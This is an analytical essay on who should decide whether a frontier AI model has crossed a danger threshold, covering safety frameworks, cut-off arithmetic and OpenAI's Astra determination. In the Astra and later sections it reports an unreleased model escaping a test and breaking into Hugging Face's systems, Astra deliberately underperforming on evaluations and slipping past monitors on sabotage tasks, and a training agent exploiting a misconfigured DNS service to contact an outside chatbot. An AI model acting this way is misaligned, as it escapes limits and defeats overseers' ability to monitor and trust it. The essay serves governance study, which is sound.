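# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model has crossed a danger threshold

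## What a threshold determination is and which decisions it contains

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that equals or surpasses the most capable existing models. That is roughly the definition in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises that 16 developers made in May 2024. These models write software, browse the web and operate computers, and many of their skills can be used for harmful purposes as readily as for useful ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a model that helps scientists find new medicines might also help terrorists find new toxins.

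Developers run dangerous-capability tests, usually called evaluations, to learn what a new model could do if misused. The quickest are sets of exam questions. In an uplift trial, which takes much longer, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a difficult task. Testers can also have the model work alone on a task such as breaking into a practice network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used several methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, mentions trials with novices, a test of automated pathogen acquisition and a public biology benchmark.

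A safety framework is a developer's published policy for how it will respond to such results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. These most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. A threshold determination is the judgment that a particular model has, has not, or may have crossed a capability threshold.

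### From test results to release

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron. (Heron and its test scores are invented.) The company's framework requires stronger safeguards to be in place before release if a model can significantly help a person with basic scientific training make and use a biological weapon.

Heron answers nine in ten exam questions on laboratory methods correctly, about as many as a specialist would. The company then runs an uplift trial with a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. Science graduates with Heron complete 52% of the steps, and those with only a search engine complete 38%. The company's biologists disagree about whether a difference of 14 percentage points would matter in a real attempt. The chief executive decides to treat Heron as over the threshold.

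That designation triggers the "then" half of the rule. Engineers add filters that block dangerous exchanges. They also tighten protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief with a copy could run Heron without the filters. Another team spends three weeks trying to get past the filters and succeeds once, and the engineers close the gap. Someone must then judge whether the protections are good enough for the company to release Heron to everyone. If not, the company can offer it only to vetted laboratories or hold it back.

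Most frameworks follow this two-stage order, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The first threshold concerns what the model can do, and the second concerns whether the company may train or deploy it further once safeguards are in place. The if-then form appeals because a company can commit itself before the danger exists. The company avoids paying for heavy safeguards too early and has less room to delay them once they are due.

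### Four decisions

People often ask whether a model is "safe to release" as though one judgment would settle it. Heron's case contained four:

- **Setting the threshold:** choosing which abilities count as dangerous, and at what level.
- **Threshold determination:** judging whether this model has reached that level.
- **Safeguard judgment:** deciding whether the protections around the model are good enough for a stated use.
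- **Acting on the result:** continuing training, releasing, restricting or stopping.

A biologist who thinks 14 points are trivial objects to the company's decision about Heron's capabilities, while a security engineer who thinks the filters leak objects to its decision about the safeguards. Evidence that settles one objection will not settle the other. Anthropic recognised this difference in 2024, when it began writing separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

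Setting the threshold continues long after the first draft of a framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold for automated research if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. This wording left open whether a model crosses the threshold when AI tools speed up research a great deal but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that it does not. Whoever can revise the definition can therefore settle some determinations before anyone runs a test.

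The step from a determination to action also involves a choice, so two companies could agree that a model had crossed a threshold and then do different things. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 versions are looser. Anthropic publishes what it believes the whole industry should do at each threshold, says it cannot promise to do all of it alone, and explains in a periodic Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of proceeding justify the risks. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

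### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm may be, given how severe it is. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collect examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

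Some invented arithmetic shows how the two kinds of threshold come apart. Say that 200 people a year would try to misuse Heron to make a weapon, and that Heron raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The expected number of additional successes is

200 × 2/100,000 = 0.004 per year.

If filters stop nine attempts in ten, the figure falls to 0.0004. If the limit is 0.001 per year, Heron exceeds it only without filters. But if the number of people who try rises to 1,000, the figure with filters becomes 0.002, which is over the limit, even though Heron has not changed and every capability test would give the same result.

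A risk threshold tracks what the public cares about. It also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, and because the limit is fixed beforehand, managers cannot decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed, and a company under pressure to meet a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

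Lawmakers sometimes use a third and cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Computation is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

### Why the tests leave room for judgment

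Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds, but they are still hard to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

Part of the difficulty is the wording. A threshold phrased as "significant help" needs a point of comparison, and companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, measures help against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compares a model with whatever is available now, including other companies' freely downloadable models. Heron could therefore cross the threshold by OpenAI's comparison but not by Microsoft's. With a moving comparison like Microsoft's, a series of models can also add up to a large increase in danger without any of them crossing the threshold, because each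 is only slightly more helpful than the last. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed comparison avoids that problem, but a company that keeps to one may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

The evidence is often inconclusive as well. After more than two years under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

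Companies have responded by treating a model as over a threshold because tests cannot rule it out, which can be called a precautionary designation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards anyway. It reasoned similarly about its Astra model's hacking capabilities in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

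Under a precautionary designation, a company must apply the safeguards if it is in doubt, and needs good evidence to leave them off. Someone still has to judge how much doubt is enough at every level of the framework. To release Claude Opus 4 under the stronger protections, for example, Anthropic also had to rule out a need for the still stricter set above them. The designation can be temporary, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A company that says only that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold gives other companies and governments a weak reason to act, and Anthropic counts this among the disappointments of its policy.

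### Dividing a decision right

A decision right is recognised authority to make, approve, block or reverse one of the four decisions. It can be divided among several people. *Separation of Ownership and Control*, by the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), divides any decision in an organisation into four steps. It groups initiation (proposing a course of action) and implementation (carrying it out) as decision management, and ratification (approving the proposal) and monitoring (checking how the people responsible performed) as decision control.

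Fama and Jensen argue that the people who manage a decision should not also control it when they do not bear most of its financial consequences, because managers who spend other people's money will otherwise tend to serve themselves. But some information is so detailed that it is hard to pass on. In a small firm where one or two people hold nearly all of it, Fama and Jensen think it efficient to let them both manage and control, provided that they also own the firm. In large organisations the knowledge is spread among many people, so those who have it should make proposals and someone else should approve them.

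The procedure for Anthropic's Risk Reports in version 3.4 of its policy fits the scheme fairly well.

| Step | Who takes it at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Initiation | Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report; colleagues criticise it |
| Ratification | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, give approval. If the case for proceeding leans heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, must approve too |
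| Implementation | Staff train and deploy models and run the safeguards |
| Monitoring | The board and the trust receive the decision and the internal criticism; about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures |

The separation is only partial, since the chief executive runs the company that builds the model and also approves the judgment about its dangers. Fama and Jensen studied private organisations that people join by contract, and they were concerned with losses to investors, but much of the harm from a misjudged frontier model would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. Their scheme helps describe how to split a decision, but market competition does not ensure that companies will split this one in the public's interest.

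### The candidates and the criteria

The 2024 Seoul commitments largely let companies choose who decides. Signatories promised to set thresholds, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments "as appropriate", and to assess whether their models had breached them. They would go ahead only if they themselves judged that the remaining risk stayed below the thresholds, and in the extreme case would not develop or deploy a model at all. For accountability, they promised to maintain internal governance arrangements and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that nobody outside takes part.

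Authority over one of the four decisions, or over a single step of one, could plausibly go to company leadership, internal safety officers, boards and trusts bound to a mission, outside auditors, or governments. Four criteria help in comparing these options.

**Information access** is what the holder can see: the test results, the model itself, the design of the safeguards, and the doubts staff raised. A holder that can run its own tests has better access than one that receives only a summary from the company.

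**Incentives** are what the holder stands to gain or lose from each answer, including revenue, salary, reputation, legal liability and political standing. They also include whether the holder suffers more for stopping a harmless model or for passing a dangerous one.

**Legitimacy** is whether the people who would bear the risk have good reason to accept this holder's authority. It matters most in setting thresholds, where someone must weigh possible deaths against possible benefits. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, accepts that the final decision on acceptable risk requires public discussion and suitable governance. A threshold determination seems more factual, but a precautionary designation requires choosing how much doubt the public should live with.

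**Capacity** is the ability to reach a sound decision in time and ensure it is followed. It takes specialists, computing power, money and, for any holder of the decision outside the company, some means of enforcement. A regulator with full access to Heron would have the information but lack the capacity if nobody on its staff could interpret the uplift trial. An auditor with excellent biologists would also lack capacity if it had no power to delay the release.

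## How information and incentives change the answer

A decision-maker outside the company usually has less to gain from a release but also tends to know less about the model. Simple decision theory helps show which difference matters more.

### The cut-off rule

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, they declare that a model below the threshold has crossed it, and the company faces unnecessary safeguards or delay. In a miss, they pass a model that has crossed it. Let C_fa and C_miss be the losses from a false alarm and a miss, and let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is over the threshold.

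Declaring the threshold crossed is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. Declaring the model below the threshold has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The holder should therefore declare the threshold crossed when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa,

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%, and the holder should treat many models as over the threshold even while believing they are probably below it. Precautionary designations follow the same logic as an example in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

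The formula above also appears in a medical model of when to treat. A doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. B corresponds to the loss from a miss, and H to the loss from a false alarm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out to improve this model by adding a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Two patients with identical test results can then have different cut-offs without either making an error.

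### Whose costs count

Two holders of a decision about an AI model can differ in the same way, because each has reason to count the costs that it bears itself. A false alarm costs the company sales and engineering time. Most of the harm from a miss would fall on strangers. If the company bears only a share s of that harm, its own cut-off is

C_fa / (C_fa + s × C_miss),

which rises as s falls.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives two reasons why s may be small even when the law makes a firm liable. A firm cannot pay more than its assets, and victims may never sue, because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread thinly over many people. If a company with $20 billion in assets has a model that causes $100 billion of harm, and the victims have an even chance of winning in court, the company expects to pay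 $10 billion, or 10% of the harm. If the victims' chance is one in 40, it expects to pay 0.5%.

Real values of s are uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harms from AI can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that, on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could clearly pay a $20 billion claim, while several start-ups plausibly could not. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected limited assets to be the main problem but concluded that other pressures, including the race for market share, probably distort developers' choices more. Trout also notes that the standard model leaves out future profits and everything managers value besides money. Both could make a company more careful than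 legal liability alone would.

Raising s through stricter liability may not change behaviour. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to other firms, with fees based on usage. In this model, making the developer liable for accidents leaves every firm's investment and profits unchanged, because the developer passes the cost on in higher fees.

### A worked example

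The figures in this example are illustrative. Missing a model that is over the threshold costs society $100 billion, and a false alarm costs $1 billion. A decision-maker who counts all of these costs would therefore declare a model over the threshold if the chance that it is exceeds a cut-off of 1/101, or about 1%. Among models like Heron, 5% are over the threshold, so that is Heron's chance of being over it before any testing.

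The company has a test that flags 95% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous, and the test flags 475 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 harmless models, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Among the models it clears, 25 are dangerous and 9,025 are harmless, so a cleared model has a 0.28% chance of being dangerous.

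If the company bears 10% of the harm, a miss costs it 100 units and its cut-off is 10/110, or 9.1%, so it follows the test. The 25 misses and 475 false alarms cost society 29,750 units, or 2.975 per model. If the company bears only 0.5% of the harm, a miss costs it 5 units and its cut-off rises to 66.7%. The 50% chance of danger is below that cut-off, so the company ignores the warning, and society loses an average of 50 units per model.

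If the decision goes to an outsider who counts every cost but has a weaker test, with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a model that the test clears still has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous. That is above the outsider's 1% cut-off, so the outsider declares every model over the line, at an average loss of 9.5. With the company's test, the outsider would do as well as the company that bears 10% of the harm.

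| Decision-holder | Test | Cut-off | Decision | Average social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bearing 10% of the harm | Company's | 9.1% | Follows the test | 2.975 |
| Company bearing 0.5% of the harm | Company's | 66.7% | Treats every model as below | 50 |
| Outsider counting every cost | Weaker | 1.0% | Treats every model as over | 9.5 |
| Outsider counting every cost | Company's | 1.0% | Follows the test | 2.975 |

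Any company that bears more than 1% of the harm would follow the test result here, so even substantial bias does no damage until it outweighs the evidence. The outsider, using its own test, does worse than a moderately biased company, which shows that access can matter as much as independence.

Both conclusions rest on the generous assumptions that there is only one release and that the company has no competitors. They also assume that the company runs a single fixed test and reports the result honestly, and that the outsider gives proper weight to both false alarms and missed dangers.

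### How much bias the evidence can absorb

Economists have found similar trade-offs between bias and information inside firms. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a superior does better to let a better-informed subordinate decide than to rely on the subordinate's reports, if their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's own uncertainty. Deimen (2023) finds that the better-informed division of a firm should sometimes decide even when another division has more at stake.

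*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies yes-or-no choices, which are closer to threshold determinations. In its model, an adviser who favours acceptance reports to a superior who has no information of her own. Up to a critical level of bias, the result is the same whether the superior follows the advice or hands the decision to the adviser. Beyond that level, a superior who was initially inclined to reject should disregard the advice.

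In their model, though, even a small bias does some harm, because evidence varies in strength. The adviser accepts projects on slightly weaker evidence than the superior would, so more bad ones get through. This effect doesn't appear in the worked example because its test has only two results. If a borderline score implied a 5% chance of danger, the company that bears 10% of the harm would treat the model as below the threshold, but an outsider who counted everyone's losses would not. The disputed difference of 14 percentage points in Heron's uplift trial is also evidence that varies in strength.

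Repeated releases make the same bias more dangerous over time. Suppose that after several generations of progress, a new model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold before it is tested. A clean result on the company's test lowers that chance to 2.2%. An outsider who counted every loss would stop clearing models, at an average loss of 7. The company that bears 10% of the harm still has a cut-off of 9.1%, so it keeps releasing models with clean results, at an average loss of 15.35.

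Tests may also fall behind the models. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) simulate testing successive models on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. In one hypothetical case, a set of tests with modest but uniform sensitivity misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. When the testers have few tests for dangers above 6, that figure rises to 40%. Bova and colleagues argue that competition makes such gaps more likely because companies put their resources into releasing sooner. They also warn that people on a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then look for evidence to justify the dismissal. Half of all warnings in the worked example are false, so a dismissal would often sound reasonable.

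Competition can also raise the company's cut-off. If a delay would let a rival take its customers, a false alarm might cost the company more than 100 units instead of 10. Its cut-off would then be above 50% even if it bore 10% of the harm, and it would release models that its own test had flagged. Much of this extra cost would not be a loss to society, since the customers would still get a model from the rival.

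Even a company that would follow a test's result may be unwilling to pay for the test. Without one, the company that bears 10% of the harm would treat every model as below the threshold and expect to lose 5 units per model. Testing cuts that loss to 0.725 units, so the company would pay at most about 4.3 units for a test that saves society 47.

### What access is worth

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they keep much of this private. In the worked example, sharing one test result removed the outsider's disadvantage, but a real company can choose which tests to run and which results to share.

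Suppose the company runs five versions of its test and shares only the most reassuring result. If the versions err independently, 23% of dangerous models will pass at least one of them, compared with 5% for a single test. An outsider who takes the results at face value then has an average loss of 11.3, which is worse than the 9.5 from declaring every model over the threshold. If the outsider learns that the company is selecting results, it will stop trusting clean ones and go back to declaring every model over the threshold, with the same loss of 9.5 it would have without access.

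Publishing every result does not fully solve this. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug approval when a company discloses all its findings but controls when to stop testing. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough to persuade the approver. When testing is free and delay does no harm, the approver then lets through too many harmful drugs, but can prevent this by committing to a standard in advance.

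Henry and Ottaviani find that leaving more authority with the company is often better for society when testing is expensive or delay is costly. The approver does not pay for the tests, so it demands too many, and the company abandons some good drugs too early. An approver that also ignores the company's gains from approval will be stricter than society would want. But committing to a standard in advance is better for both sides than letting the approver keep asking for more evidence, because the committed standard is more lenient and gives the company more reason to continue testing.

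Good evidence is also of little use to an outsider who weighs the two errors badly. Officials who expect blame for a disaster but not for a delayed product may give too little weight to false alarms. In the worked example, a false alarm causes society a loss of 10 units. An outsider who counted that loss as less than 2.8 units would declare every model over the line, even with the company's test. Other outsiders, such as auditors who depend on fees from the companies they check or drug reviewers with a deadline to meet, may lean towards release. Excessive strictness does fairly little harm in the example only because the loss from a false alarm is so small. If that loss were 100 units instead of 10, declaring every model over the line would lose 95 units per model, nearly twice as much as never raising the alarm.

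Sometimes the company's own test is too inaccurate for sharing its results to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which some models performed worse during evaluations than in other settings. If this reduced the test's sensitivity from 95% to 80%, a model that passed would still have a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, and an outsider who counted every loss would again refuse to clear any model.

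Authority can be shared between firms and a regulator. Shavell considers firms that know their own risks but bear only part of the harm, and a regulator that cannot tell risky firms from safer ones and must set one standard for all. If society can use only one method, regulation works better when firms bear little of the harm or differ little in risk, and liability works better otherwise. In many cases it is best to use both. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would alone, because the prospect of paying damages leads the riskier firms to do more than the minimum. When firms would bear very little of the harm, the prospect of damages is too weak to affect them, and the regulator has to set its standard as if no firm would exceed it.

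## When company leadership decides

At the largest AI developers, senior executives or committees inside the company have the final say over a dangerous model. The titles differ.

| Company and framework | Who gives the final approval |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
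| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal governance councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team, which can also demand more tests or safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | Designated "risk owners" answer for particular risks |

xAI differs from most of the others in how much it relies on numerical benchmarks, as METR points out. A numerical rule leaves less to argue about once the results are in. The discretion moves to whoever picks the benchmark and the passing score.

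In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes who decides and who checks. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept, so their leaders had no fixed figure to compare a model's risk against.

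These grades are for written policies, but a company can ignore a good policy or take more care than its policy requires. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses a panel of reviewers to grade the companies themselves. It gave three of them failing grades: xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger,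 and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

The procedure starts with automated tests on every model that might cross a threshold. Before each test, staff choose a score that would suggest a crossing. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find ways to draw out more.

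Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as a laboratory study. It bases this judgment partly on the test scores and also considers how sound the tests were.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. It lists each way the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against it, how well those protections performed and how much risk remains. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

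OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so staff have some way to find out if their leaders overruled the advice. People outside the company have no vote, though OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available.

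The chief executive can therefore accept a risk that the company's own experts consider too high. The procedure makes this harder to do quietly, because two reports and a written recommendation will be on file.

### The Astra determination

OpenAI first had to deal with the Critical threshold in August 2026. In July, one of its unreleased research models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved, but OpenAI was receiving results on Astra's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day.

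A model meets that threshold if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and tightened security around the model's weights. It monitored Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

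On 18 August, OpenAI gave details of a wider slowdown. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for the new monitoring at about 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

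The framework gave little guidance on what to do next. It listed the safeguards OpenAI would need for High hacking ability, but for Critical ability it required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability, but Astra reached it before the update.

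The wording of OpenAI's framework leaves it unclear whether the company kept to its own rule. OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, which is less than a halt to development. But on 7 August it had said only that it could not rule out Critical ability. If the rule required a halt only after a confirmed crossing, OpenAI had until its final determination to specify the missing safeguards. If the rule also required a halt after a precautionary designation, the smaller-scale training is hard to reconcile with it. The people who had to choose between these readings also wanted to finish the model.

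The determination came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence for it was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had been disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

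The same announcement contained the safeguard judgment. OpenAI believed that its protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release Astra, with the most advanced hacking abilities at first open only to a small group of testers. It gave these among its reasons:

- When testers tried to trick the models into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%.
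- In tests with decoy targets, based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards went after the decoys 56% of the time. Astra never did.
- Further filters and monitors would catch some of what the model's own refusals missed.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A finding in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, weakens the case. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is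 a fair point about Astra's normal behavior, but monitoring is meant to catch abnormal behavior, and it had become less reliable for that purpose.

OpenAI's finding that Astra had crossed the threshold left little room for bias, because a working attack on a browser is hard to dispute. No comparable result could show that the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI had no earlier Critical standard to measure them against. It wrote the new requirements and judged that it had met them. On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. None of the three announcements about Astra names the person who made these decisions. Under the framework, the decision to release was up to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate.

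### Changing the rule

Leaders who find a threshold inconvenient can also change it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers that could trigger safeguards. It said that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. It would continue to address persuasion through its usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning. These reasons may be good, but under the revised framework even an extraordinarily persuasive model would not need the advisory group's attention for that ability.

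The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

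The company's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm when a rival's model lacks them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters turn away 1,000 would-be attackers a year, and 800 of them get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. The filters then keep only 200 people from getting dangerous help, while honest customers face as many mistaken refusals as before.

The argument is flawed because, using the same numbers, OpenAI's filters would be worth five times as much if the rival had filters too. Each company's safeguards therefore matter most when the others have them. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival gives the next company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows this down, but it ties the standard to the weakest developer, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

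Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause if it could not make a model adequately safe. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on publishing risk assessments but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

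Both sides have a point. A pledge that a company will certainly break misleads the public, and Anthropic was open about dropping its own. But a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company's business, which is usually when competitors are close, so dropping it for that reason removes it in the situation it was written for.

Developers also need to revise their frameworks as they learn what they failed to foresee when setting thresholds. The timing of a revision helps to show whether it is a correction or an excuse. OpenAI began its latest rewrite when Astra was near the Critical threshold and a release was approaching. It had some justification, because it still needed to write the Critical safeguards. If it had written them a year earlier, nobody could have suspected it of fitting the standard to the model.

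OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. It covers the models that those laws regulate. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and those who may propose changes include its own head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel.

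### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI stopped training again less than three weeks after releasing Astra. On 20 September an agent in a training exercise exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

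During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

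OpenAI's training safety guidelines specify who must sign off on a training run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site. The training team writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a vice-president, the safety lead and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

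Giving each of the three reviewers a veto lets the most cautious one decide. It may also catch more mistakes. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would spot it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice, all three read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss some of the same things. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account of the risk, one not written by the training team.

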